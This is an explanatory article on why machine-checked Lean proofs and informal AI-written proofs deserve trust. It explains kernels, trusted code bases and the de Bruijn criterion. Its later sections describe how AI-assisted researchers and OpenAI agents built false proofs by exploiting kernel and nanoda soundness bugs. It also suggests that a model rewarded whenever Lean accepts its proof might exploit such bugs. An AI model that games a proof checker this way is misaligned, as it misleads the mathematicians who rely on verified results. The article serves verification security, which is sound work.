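# Machine-checked formal proofs and informal AI-written proofs as grounds for trust

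## What are the two kinds of proof, and what must a reader trust in each?

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows why a statement must be true in every case it covers. Trying a few examples may suggest that the sum of two even numbers is always even, but a proof establishes it for every pair. Mathematicians build new results on old proofs, so one mistake can undermine work that others do years later. AI systems now write proofs in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Readers have to decide which of these papers to believe, and how they decide depends on which of two forms a proof takes.

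An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, as are nearly all proofs in journals and textbooks. It can be perfectly rigorous, but it leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply, and it depends on a grader (a person or, increasingly, an AI model) to judge whether the argument is correct. Some proofs are too long for a grader to check fully. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof after years of review, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

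A formal proof is written in a precise logical language and is complete enough for a program to check every step. Andrej Bauer's *What is a formal proof?* (Mathematics and Computation) defines it as "a complete derivation tree in a formal system". Every line is either a starting assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. Typing out the whole derivation would be tedious, so people use a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. They type something much shorter, and the software reconstructs the rest.

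Most of the recent AI announcements involve a proof assistant called Lean (Rocq, formerly Coq, and Isabelle are two others). Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Mathematicians took it up later, and a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organisation, now develops it. Its main mathematical library, Mathlib, is a shared collection of definitions and theorems from which authors can import standard facts. Lean has checked the proofs of the theorems, and human experts have reviewed the definitions.

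Lean's kernel is the small component that alone determines whether Lean accepts a formal proof. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing but check. Tactics are programs that build pieces of a proof so that the author doesn't have to write them out. Bugs in a tactic don't put the result at risk, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic builds and rejects any piece that breaks the rules.

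### The same theorem in prose and in Lean

Bates College's *Lesson Three* (2012), a student handout, defines an integer as even if it equals 2*j* for some integer *j*, then proves the theorem about even sums roughly as follows.

> Suppose *m* and *n* are even. By definition, *m* = 2*j* and *n* = 2*k* for some integers *j* and *k*. Therefore *m* + *n* = 2*j* + 2*k* = 2(*j* + *k*). Since *j* + *k* is an integer, *m* + *n* is twice an integer, and so it is even.

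The official Lean textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, has a formal version. With the handout's letters in place of the textbook's, it looks like this:

```
def IsEven (m : Nat) := ∃ j, m = 2 * j

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ =>
    ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The keyword `def` marks the first line as a definition. `(m : Nat)` means that `m` is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The sign `:=` separates the name from what it stands for, and `∃` means "there exists". So `IsEven m` is the claim that there is a number `j` with `m = 2 * j`.

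The word `theorem` begins the claim to be proved, and `sum_of_evens` is an arbitrary label. The first pair of brackets introduces two natural numbers, `m` and `n`. In the next pair, `hm` names the hypothesis that `m` is even, and `hn` does the same for `n`. The conclusion, `IsEven (m + n)`, comes after the colon at the end of the line. Everything up to `:=` is the statement of the theorem, and the proof follows.

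The proof first uses `match` to unpack the two hypotheses. A number is even if it is twice some number, so `hm` contains such a number, `j`, and a proof `hj` that `m = 2 * j`. The angle brackets group the two as a pair. Likewise, `hn` contains `k` and `hk`. After the arrow `=>`, the author must give the same kind of pair for `m + n`, which is the number `j + k` and a proof that `m + n` is twice `j + k`.

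For the remaining proof, `by` introduces a tactic called `rw`, short for "rewrite", which substitutes equals for equals. It uses `hj` and `hk` to turn `m + n` into `2 * j + 2 * k`. It then uses the library theorem `Nat.mul_add`, x(y + z) = xy + xz, to expand `2 * (j + k)` on the other side. Both sides are now the same expression, so `rw` completes the proof using the fact that any expression equals itself.

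The code follows the handout's argument almost line for line. The handout has to state that *j* + *k* is an integer, but the code doesn't, because in Lean the sum of two terms of type `Nat` has type `Nat`, and the kernel checks types throughout.

A typical beginner's mistake shows how the two kinds of checking differ. Suppose a student writes *m* = 2*j* and *n* = 2*j*, using the same letter twice. The algebra that follows is correct and the conclusion is true, but the argument covers only the case where *m* and *n* are equal. *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even*, an annotated version of the proof, explains at this line why the definition requires two different letters. A hurried grader could miss the mistake. The nearest equivalent in the code is to write `j + j` instead of `j + k`, which leaves two sides that do not match after `rw`, so Lean reports an error.

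The two theorems also cover different numbers. The handout's theorem is about integers, including negative ones, while the Lean theorem is about `Nat`, which excludes them. The code therefore proves a narrower theorem than the handout's, although the English summary "the sum of two even numbers is even" fits both. This does no harm here, and an author could fix it by restating the Lean theorem for integers. But no error message will reveal the mismatch, because the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, not against the English sentence.

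### What a reader takes on trust

Very few people who rely on a theorem have checked its proof, so in practice they rely on other things being in order. With an informal proof they trust that

- each step of the argument is valid;
- the grader noticed any gap there was to notice;
- the earlier results that the proof cites really hold.

With a formal proof they trust that

- the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement;
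- nobody assumed anything on the side;
- the formal statement means what its author intended.

A Lean proof can depend on side assumptions even though Lean requires a justification for every step. An author can postulate statements without proving them, or write `sorry` in place of a proof that isn't written yet. For example, Learn X in Y Minutes, a programming tutorial, states the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers, in one line of Lean and puts `sorry` where the proof should be. Lean processes such a file and issues a warning. The gap is easy to see in one line, but finding a `sorry` or a stray postulate in a million lines takes a deliberate search.

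A reader must trust the results cited in a prose proof, but not those cited in a formal one. A mathematician may cite a theorem from a 1974 paper without having read its proof. Lean accepts a citation only if the cited theorem is in the library or the project, where it must either have a proof or be explicitly marked as missing one. Meeting this requirement takes time. In Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), Sang-il Oum of Korea's Institute for Basic Science explained that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that works in Lean, is slow because it must prove from scratch any result the library lacks, while a model that writes prose can simply use the known result.

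Length also adds much more to what a reader must trust in a prose proof than in a formal one. In a thousand-page prose proof, a step can fail on any page, and a grader can tire. A longer formal proof means more work for a machine, but the statement that a person has to read may stay as short as it was if the definitions behind it are already in Mathlib, which they are not always. In an extreme case, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the company's model Claude. He published no conventional paper with it, only a short note and some 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician released a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo,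 a 900-page draft that Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians were still working through the draft when Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* appeared.

The communities' joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints in full, rests on four points: the formal statement is the right one, the library compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and several separate checkers accept the proof. Two of these concern the formal statement, so it helped a good deal that Alpöge had not written it. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before there was a proof it could have been tailored to fit. So far, though, Alpöge's code does not give readers an explanation of why the hypothesis is true, which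 a good prose proof would provide along with the verdict.

### How AI systems produce each kind

As of late 2026, AI systems produce both kinds of proof, and often the same system produces both. General reasoning models write prose, much as a mathematician would. OpenAI ran such a model on all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research-level questions, and *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that correctness there "is hard to establish without expert review". Other systems write Lean directly. One of them, AlphaProof, trained on about 80 million formal statements and helped Google DeepMind reach a silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean's own timeline credits a newer system, AxiomProver, with eight of the twelve problems in the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A third route is autoformalization, in which an AI system translates existing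 mathematical prose into a formal language. In early 2026 a start-up's AI agent did this for Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on sphere packing. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* reports that such work used to take specialists months or years. By September, Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity. The routes are also used together. For an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic had Claude write a paper, two staff mathematicians examine it, and Claude and a third colleague produce a Lean version in parallel.

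A reader in late 2026 may face prose alone, code alone, or a paper with code attached, and both prose and code have had problems so far. Xena reports that three of OpenAI's 722 papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. Of the roughly 290 results that did come with Lean code, about 38 had code that does not even state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it (OpenAI had never claimed that it did). Lean itself has had a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. A committee of five physicists is still grading OpenAI's 1,147-page prose proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that they are holding the text back because they "would like to be convinced that it is correct". Both kinds of proof therefore require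 a reader to trust something, and which kind deserves more belief depends on which of the things trusted are unreliable, and by how much.

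## How does a small checker verify a proof that nobody has read?

Lean's kernel can check a proof without mathematical judgement because Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. A type is a kind of thing, such as `Nat`, and a term is one thing of that kind, such as 7. Type checkers in many programming languages stop a programmer from passing text to a function that takes a number. In Lean, the same sort of check determines whether a proof proves the given statement.

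In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. The statement "*p* implies *q*" is the type `p → q`, whose terms are functions that turn any proof of `p` into a proof of `q`. The statement "*p* and *q*" is the type `And p q`, whose terms are pairs of a proof of `p` and a proof of `q`. A statement about every number *n* is a type of functions that take any *n* and return a proof of the statement for that *n*. Lean also has a type `False`, which is defined with no way of making a term. If the kernel accepted a term of type `False` without an added assumption, it would be unsound.

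### A short proof, rule by rule

Suppose a user wants to prove that "*p* and *q*" implies "*q* and *p*". In Lean the user could write:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

`Prop` is the type of all statements, so `p : Prop` declares that `p` is a statement. The word `fun` begins a function, which here takes a proof `h` of "*p* and *q*" and returns its two halves in the opposite order. Before the kernel does anything, another part of Lean expands the theorem into a fully explicit form:

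```
stated type:  (p : Prop) → (q : Prop) → And p q → And q p

proof term:   fun (p : Prop) => fun (q : Prop) => fun (h : And p q) =>
                And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

The term uses three items from Lean's library. `And.intro` makes a pair, and the other two take a pair apart:

```
And.intro : (a : Prop) → (b : Prop) → a → b → And a b
And.left  : (a : Prop) → (b : Prop) → And a b → a
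And.right : (a : Prop) → (b : Prop) → And a b → b
```

The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the stated type. It has a rule for each form of expression. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, gives these rules in pseudocode. They work as follows for this theorem.

1. The kernel checks that the stated type really is a type. Each of its parts is one, so the whole is too.
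2. The proof term starts with `fun (p : Prop)`. The rule for `fun` is to create a placeholder of the declared type and then work out the type of what follows. The kernel applies this rule three times, which gives it placeholders `p` and `q` of type `Prop` and `h` of type `And p q`. It uses nothing about `p` and `q` except their type, which is why the theorem covers every pair of statements.
3. Next comes `And.intro`, the name of an item in the library. The rule for a name is to look up its type, which the kernel already checked when the item entered the library.
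4. `And.intro` has four arguments. The rule for an argument is to check that it has the type the function expects, then substitute it into the rest of the function's type. The first argument, `q`, has type `Prop` as required, which leaves `(b : Prop) → q → b → And q b`. After the second, `p`, what remains is `q → p → And q p`. The third argument must therefore be a proof of `q` and the fourth a proof of `p`.
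5. The third argument is `And.right p q h`. By the same rules, `And.right p q` has type `And p q → q`, and `h` has type `And p q`, so the result is a proof of `q`. Likewise `And.left p q h` is a proof of `p`. The whole expression after the three `fun`s therefore has type `And q p`.
6. The kernel puts the three placeholders back as inputs, which gives `(p : Prop) → (q : Prop) → And p q → And q p`. This is the stated type, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

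If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, the third argument would have been a proof of `p`. `And.intro` needs a proof of `q` there, so the kernel would have rejected the term at step 5.

The form of each expression determines which rule applies, so the kernel never had to search or choose between rules. A checker can therefore be short and still handle enormous proofs. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues built the smallest useful checker they could for proofs that machine code is safe to run. Type checking and comparing terms took 167 lines of C. The checker type-checked one test proof, which was 287,285 lines long when written out in full, in 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz PC.

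The final comparison is often harder than it was here, because the same type can be written in different ways. In the theorem about even numbers, the stated conclusion was `IsEven (m + n)`, but the proof supplied a term of type `∃ j, m + n = 2 * j`. To match them, the kernel has to replace `IsEven` with its definition. In other proofs it has to calculate, for instance to check that `2 + 2` equals `4`. Much of the skill in writing a fast kernel is deciding which definitions to unfold and in what order.

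### Why nobody has to trust the search

Finding the term is the hard part, but the method used to find it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. The kernel protects readers from a bad AI model just as it does from a buggy tactic. A tactic that runs forever, or a model that makes ten thousand bad guesses before a good one, only wastes time.

Keeping the search outside the kernel also stops the trusted part from growing. Appel and colleagues describe theorem provers as "often large and ugly". They argue from results of Gödel and Turing that no prover of fixed size can be general enough, so developers keep adding features to prove more theorems. A checker needs no new features when the prover improves, so an AI lab can replace its model every month while readers keep using the same kernel.

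Some projects now rely entirely on the kernel to check their proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a workflow in which AI models write proofs about a hardware design and no person reviews them, so trust rests on the kernel and the statements being proved. But the kernel covered only the step from the specification to the generated design files. A kernel can check only what is expressed in its language, and no general tool for translating hardware descriptions into Lean was publicly available, so the project had to use other equivalence-checking programs for the later steps, down to the circuit.

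The rule that the search needs no trust has one exception. Tactics are programs that run in the same process as the rest of Lean, so a hostile tactic could interfere with that process or try to add a theorem without the kernel checking it. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, users who don't export their proofs are also trusting parts of Lean outside the kernel. Exporting writes the finished terms to a file, which a separate program can check without running any tactics.

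### The LCF design and the de Bruijn criterion

Some proof assistants don't keep a finished proof that they could export. In 1972 Robin Milner was working on a proof assistant called Stanford LCF, on a machine that dozens of researchers shared and that had little more than a megabyte of memory. Complete proofs soon filled the memory, as Paulson recounts in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022). Milner decided that the next version, Edinburgh LCF, should carry out each step of a proof but store only the theorem. His colleague Mike Gordon compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

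A system that discards proofs needs another way to guarantee that each theorem had one. Milner made "theorem" a protected data type. Any part of the program can store, pass around or print a theorem, but only a few functions in the kernel can create one, and each of them applies one rule of logic. A user of such a system might prove the swap theorem with five calls. The first introduces the assumption "*p* and *q*", the next two extract *q* and *p*, the fourth joins them in the new order, and the last turns the assumption into the "if" part of the theorem. The programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating theorems, so bugs there can stop a user from proving a theorem but can't produce a false one.

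Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants rely on a small kernel to check proofs. Some well-known systems have no kernel. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) gives PVS, Mizar and ACL2 as examples, and their users have to trust the whole program.

The de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, requires a proof assistant to output proofs that a small independent program can check. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, whose definition of the criterion Paulson quotes, argue that the checker can be small even if the proof takes up several megabytes, because the program only has to confirm that every step follows one of a small number of logical rules. Someone who doubts the proof assistant's verdict can run a checker they trust.

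A system that discards its proofs does not meet this definition, and Paulson insists that LCF is an alternative to the criterion, not a version of it. But Wiedijk's grant proposal, *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, describes the criterion more loosely, as requiring only a small part of the program to be correct for the whole system to be sound. Its list of systems that meet the criterion includes HOL Light and Isabelle, which both use the LCF design. The looser wording hides a difference that matters to an outsider who doubts a theorem. They can check a stored proof with a different kernel, whereas rerunning an LCF script only sends it through the same kernel again.

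Paulson, who wrote the first version of Isabelle, defends LCF mainly because it saves memory. Proofs have grown as fast as computers have, and he could still run out of memory on a 32-gigabyte machine. He would rather use that memory to run six proof-finding programs at once than to store finished proofs. He also thinks neither design will satisfy a sceptical mathematician, since an independent checker is one more "great heap of computer code". He therefore wants the proof script to be readable, with the intermediate claims written out. A reader might even notice a wrong definition, because the steps would not go as expected.

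The memory argument is weaker for Lean today. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean checkers, the export of all of Mathlib is 5.9 gigabytes. Lean's official kernel rechecks it in about 34 minutes of standardised processor time, using 9.9 gigabytes of memory. In *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting*, Färber (2021) also argues that stored proofs are useful because they can be checked without trusting the proof assistant, and many assistants are so complex, and change so often, that verifying them is hardly worth the effort.

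Stored proofs also help when a company announces a theorem proved by AI, because the company has a stake in the result and often controls the software that produced it. If the company publishes the formal proof, readers can check it on their own machines with a program that somebody else wrote, so they don't have to trust the company or its software. Paulson's point about readable scripts still holds, and 17 million lines of AI-written Lean are far from his ideal.

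### What is in the trusted base?

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be a real one. The kernel is the obvious part, and its size roughly indicates how hard it would be for a person to inspect. The size of Lean's kernel is uncertain. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) told the Lean community that he had praised Lean's small core for years but couldn't tell people who asked how small it was. The mathematician Floris van Doorn tentatively put the official kernel at about 20,000 lines. He added that nobody had deliberately kept it as small as possible, and that the line between the kernel and the rest of Lean isn't entirely sharp.

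| Checker | Lines of code | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel's minimal checker | 803 | The whole program, including 428 lines for reading input | Appel and colleagues |
| HOL Light | about 700 | Kernel only | Wiedijk |
| Coq | about 14,000 | Kernel only | Wiedijk |
| nanoda and lean4lean, two independent Lean checkers | about 6,000 to 8,000 | The whole program, including code that displays statements | Dvořák |
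| Lean's official kernel | about 20,000 | Kernel only, and a guess | Dvořák |

The figures span more than two decades and don't all measure the same thing, but they still vary widely. Wiedijk puts production software at around two bugs per thousand lines. At that rate, HOL Light's kernel would have one or two bugs and Lean's about 40. This estimate is crude, and most bugs in a checker do not make it unsound. Appel and colleagues used a larger proof tool called Twelf for several years and found bugs that made it fail on valid proofs, but never one that made it accept an invalid proof. They had not tried to attack it, though, and they admit that an adversary who studied the checker might find such a bug.

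A kernel is source code, so it must be compiled before it can run. A malicious compiler could detect that it was compiling a proof checker and insert a back door. Appel and colleagues suggest compiling the checker with several different compilers and running every version on the same proof. They also considered reading the compiled program by hand. This would have been tedious but possible for their checker, which compiled to 3,900 machine instructions, but hardly possible for a kernel with 20,000 lines of source code.

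The checker also depends on a runtime system (the support code that a programming language supplies to its programs), an operating system and a processor. Anyone can easily guard against random faults in these by repeating the check on another computer.

Arithmetic is a less obvious part of the trusted base. In Lean's logic the number 100 is the successor of 99, which is the successor of 98, and so on down to zero. Calculating with large numbers this way would take far too long, so the kernel can pass sums and products to an ordinary big-number library. If the library returned a wrong product, the kernel would accept a false equation. A second checker that uses a different library could expose the mistake.

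Finally, there are the rules of the logic and the statement of the theorem. In Appel's project these took 1,865 lines, more than twice the length of the program, because the statement had to define what a Sparc processor does with each instruction. No checker can settle whether such a statement means what people take it to mean, which the survey *QED at Large* (2020) treats as the informal part of trusting a proof.

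### Axioms and compiled code

The postulates that an author can add without proof are called axioms. The kernel checks only that an axiom is a well-formed statement, so an author could add `False` and then prove anything at all. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses only three axioms:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so that either can replace the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat different things as one, as they do when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number.
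- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has at least one. Together with the other two, it implies that every statement is either true or false.

Lean's reference manual calls all three benign, and mathematicians use the same principles in informal proofs, usually without mentioning them. The reader has to judge any other axiom in a Lean proof separately.

Computation is one source of additional axioms. Some proofs depend on a long calculation, such as a check of several million cases, and kernels are slow at this because they work by rewriting terms. Lean therefore allows an author to compile the calculation into machine code, run it, and have the kernel accept the answer as an axiom. This can save a lot of time, but it adds to the trusted base Lean's whole compiler and any faster code that library authors have told the compiler to use in place of Lean definitions. If one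 of those replacements behaves differently from the definition, someone could use the difference to prove a false statement.

Before version 4.29.0, Lean recorded all calculations done by compiled code under a single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. It now creates a separate axiom for each one, so a reader can see exactly which results came from compiled code. Independent checkers can't confirm these results because they don't have access to Lean's compiler. An author who wants the strictest checking has to let the kernel do the calculation instead.

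### The limit that Gödel's theorem sets

One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove the kernel itself correct. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) calls the de Bruijn criterion only a first step for this reason, and cites Candle, a project that has built such a kernel for HOL Light. Even with a perfect kernel, we still have to assume that the rules it enforces are consistent, meaning that they don't allow a proof of `False`. If they are inconsistent, every statement has a proof, so passing the kernel's check is no evidence that a statement is true.

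By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's standard logic is far stronger than that, so it can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Such a proof would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

Wiedijk explains that a proof assistant can show that its kernel follows the rules of its logic, so that *if* the logic is consistent, the kernel will never accept a proof of `False`. In 2006 John Harrison, who created HOL Light, did this for a simplified version of its kernel. To get around Gödel's theorem, he added one axiom asserting that a sufficiently large infinite set exists. The reader still has to trust this axiom, but it is a few lines of mathematics instead of several hundred lines of code.

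*Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) separates the trusted theory (the logic) from the trusted code (the program that implements it). Logicians usually defend a theory by building a model of it inside another theory they already trust, most often standard set theory. Mario Carneiro did this for the logic of Lean 3, using set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets, and Lean 4's logic differs little. Logicians have studied axioms of this kind for decades without finding a contradiction. A contradiction in set theory itself would undermine most published mathematics as well as Lean, so that risk isn't a reason to prefer prose proofs. Trusting the code is an additional risk, which a mathematician who reads a prose proof doesn't take.

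## How have proof checkers failed, and how much does a second checker help?

Soundness bugs have turned up in many proof assistants, including Isabelle and Rocq. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody ever reported one in the kernel of Lean 3. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel to make it faster, and the extensions introduced some soundness bugs. One of these, in 2022, was in the handling of large numbers. No complete second checker existed at the time to catch it. The checkers written for Lean 3 didn't work with Lean 4, and the first complete replacement was lean4lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean itself.

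Lean now has several independent checkers. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura claimed that at least one independent checker had caught each soundness bug so far. If that stayed true, a reader could run a few checkers on an AI-written proof and mostly stop worrying about soundness bugs. But AI models were getting good at finding such bugs, and much harder tests of the claim soon followed.

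An early sign came in the same month, when Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of `False`. It found seven for Rocq, two for nanoda, one for lean4lean and none for Lean's official kernel. The Rocq and Lean results can't be compared fairly, because experts had given the model more precise tips on where to look in Rocq. Finding none for Lean's kernel also didn't mean the kernel was free of bugs, as events in July showed.

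Patrick Hulin found the first of the July bugs (issue #14484) with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean released a fix on 22 July. A finished definition must not contain the placeholders that the kernel creates when it goes inside a `fun`. The kernel checked this for ordinary definitions and theorems, but not for "opaque" declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. An attacker could use the bug only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, and according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

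### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

Three days later, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it. But it was worthless, because it relied on a soundness bug that could be used to "prove" any statement.

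The official kernel's mistake was in how it handled inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to make their terms. For example, `Nat` is an inductive type whose terms are either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is harder to check when its own definition places it inside another type. A family tree, for instance, could be defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. The kernel handles the occurrence of "family tree" inside "list" by generating an auxiliary type to stand for "list of family trees".

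Types can take inputs, as "list" takes the type of its elements, and an author can define a type that never uses one of its inputs. The kernel dropped unused inputs when it generated the auxiliary type and never checked what the author had put there, so it could accept a definition containing a term that broke the rules. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that ordinary users could not run into this by accident, because the part of Lean that processes source code does check such inputs. A bad input could reach the kernel only from a program that sent it there directly.

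nanoda did check the place that the official kernel skipped, but it had a different fault. A projection is an expression that takes one field out of a structure, as one might take the first half out of a pair, and it names the type of structure that it expects. nanoda did not verify this name. Jeremy Chen had already reported the problem, and the fix went in a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean's own kernel. The copy of nanoda that accepted Kumar's proof was about a week old and did not have the fix. In the place that the official kernel never looked at, the proof had an expression that the old nanoda let through.

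On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean team pushed a fix within an hour and released it the same day. In the release notes (2026), the team warned that the bug also worked against comparator, the tool it recommends for checking proofs that might be dishonest, and told anyone who had to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

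Nobody has established how one proof came to exploit two unrelated bugs. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find this kind of bug. If the model had seen the report, users who update promptly are fairly safe, because the model needed a public description of a bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. If it found the nanoda bug on its own, it could presumably find others that no one has reported.

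The two faults may also have been less separate than de Moura's account suggests. Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists two checks missing from the official kernel, one on unused inputs and one on the name of the structure in a projection. On this account, both programs had a gap in how they checked projections. The Lean team hasn't classed the handling of projections as part of this bug, although in August it tightened one check on projection names and called the change hardening.

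People caught this false proof quickly, but it was an easy case. A disproof of Collatz would be sensational, so experts were bound to look at it closely. Kumar also wasn't trying very hard to fool them. He co-authored Candle, the verified checker for HOL Light. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a LessWrong post about a bet between two people who work with such tools, he used the disproof "cheekily" to help launch a company that uses Candle. Anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it relied on a cheat. A false proof of an unremarkable lemma in the middle of a very long project would have attracted much less attention.

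### What OpenAI's models found next

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for bugs. The first round led to six fixes, which Lean shipped on 10 August. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), three of the six mistakes were soundness bugs and a fourth may have been one. nanoda caught all six, and only one of them, a failure to recognise some expressions that can turn out to mean `Prop`, could have misled people who used comparator.

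Selsam's second round produced three more ways to prove `False`. Lean's developers fixed them in a patch release on 21 August and described them again at the top of the release notes for version 4.34.0 in September.

The first bug (#14806) was in how the kernel stored comparisons. Deciding whether two expressions are equal can be slow, so the kernel stored the pairs it had already found equal. If it had found that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c*, it also took *a* to equal *c* without comparing the two. This inference is valid, but the kernel's test for equality is incomplete and sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal. The same comparison could therefore fail at first and succeed later, depending on what the kernel had compared in between. A carefully chosen input could use this inconsistency to leave the kernel with a rule of calculation that didn't match its stated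 type. The kernel now stores only comparisons it has actually made. An OpenAI agent built two false proofs on this bug, and nanoda rejects both.

The second bug (#14807) was in the check that keeps proofs separate from data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, one proof that an even number exists might give 2 as its example and another might give 4, and Lean counts these as the same proof. If a function could take the example back out, it would follow that 2 equals 4, so the kernel must not allow it. To decide whether an expression was a statement, the kernel simplified the expression's type and checked whether the result was `Prop`. Sometimes the simplification got stuck. The kernel then treated the expression as not being a statement and skipped the safeguard, when it should have rejected the expression.

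nanoda accepted the false proof too. Lean's notes for the August patch release (2026) add that the maintainers believe lean4lean doesn't have this bug. They also record that the official kernel contained a second copy of the faulty check, next to a comment that said which function the code ought to use, so the maintainers had to make the same repair twice.

The third (#14838) was in Lean's runtime system, outside the kernel's logic. The runtime counts how many parts of a program refer to each object to determine when it can reuse the object's memory. It stored this count in 32 bits and did not check for overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an overflow could leave the official kernel working with corrupted data. nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so it was unaffected.

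All three bugs require a deliberately constructed input. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), they matter for proofs "that arrive from an untrusted source" and not for authors who only check their own code. Mathematicians who wrote their Lean proofs by hand therefore have little reason to worry about their old results. There is more reason to worry about a proof written by an AI model, particularly if the model was trained with a reward whenever Lean accepted its proof.

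### Did some kernel catch every bug?

The table sets the known bugs against the three checkers. "Accepted" means that the checker accepted a proof of something false.

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers (2022) | Accepted | No complete Lean 4 version yet | No complete version yet |
| Two bugs from Stérin's search (March 2026) | No false proof found | Accepted | Not reported |
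| One bug from Stérin's search (March 2026) | No false proof found | Not reported | Accepted |
| Stray placeholders in opaque declarations, #14484 (July) | Accepted | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unused inputs in nested types, #14576, the Collatz bug (July) | Accepted | Accepted by a week-old copy, through a separate fault since fixed | Has the same bug |
| Selsam's first six mistakes (July and August) | Three soundness bugs, perhaps four | Caught all six | Not reported |
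| Remembered comparisons, #14806 (August) | Accepted | Rejected | Not reported |
| Telling statements from data, #14807 (August) | Accepted | Accepted | Believed not to have the bug |
| Overflow in the runtime, #14838 (August) | Accepted | Unaffected | Not reported, but runs on the same runtime |

De Moura's claim holds, but only narrowly. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof, but someone who had installed nanoda a week or so earlier could have run all three checkers and seen them all accept it. For #14807, the claim depends entirely on lean4lean, and the maintainers' belief that lean4lean is free of a bug is weaker evidence than a report that it rejected the proof.

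The claim is also of limited use to a reader because it doesn't specify which checker will reject a false proof, so the reader has to run them all. The most natural choice is the official kernel plus nanoda. Comparator's public website was running nanoda by default by 1 August, but the fix for #14807 did not arrive until 21 August. For about three weeks, a false proof that used this bug could have passed both checkers.

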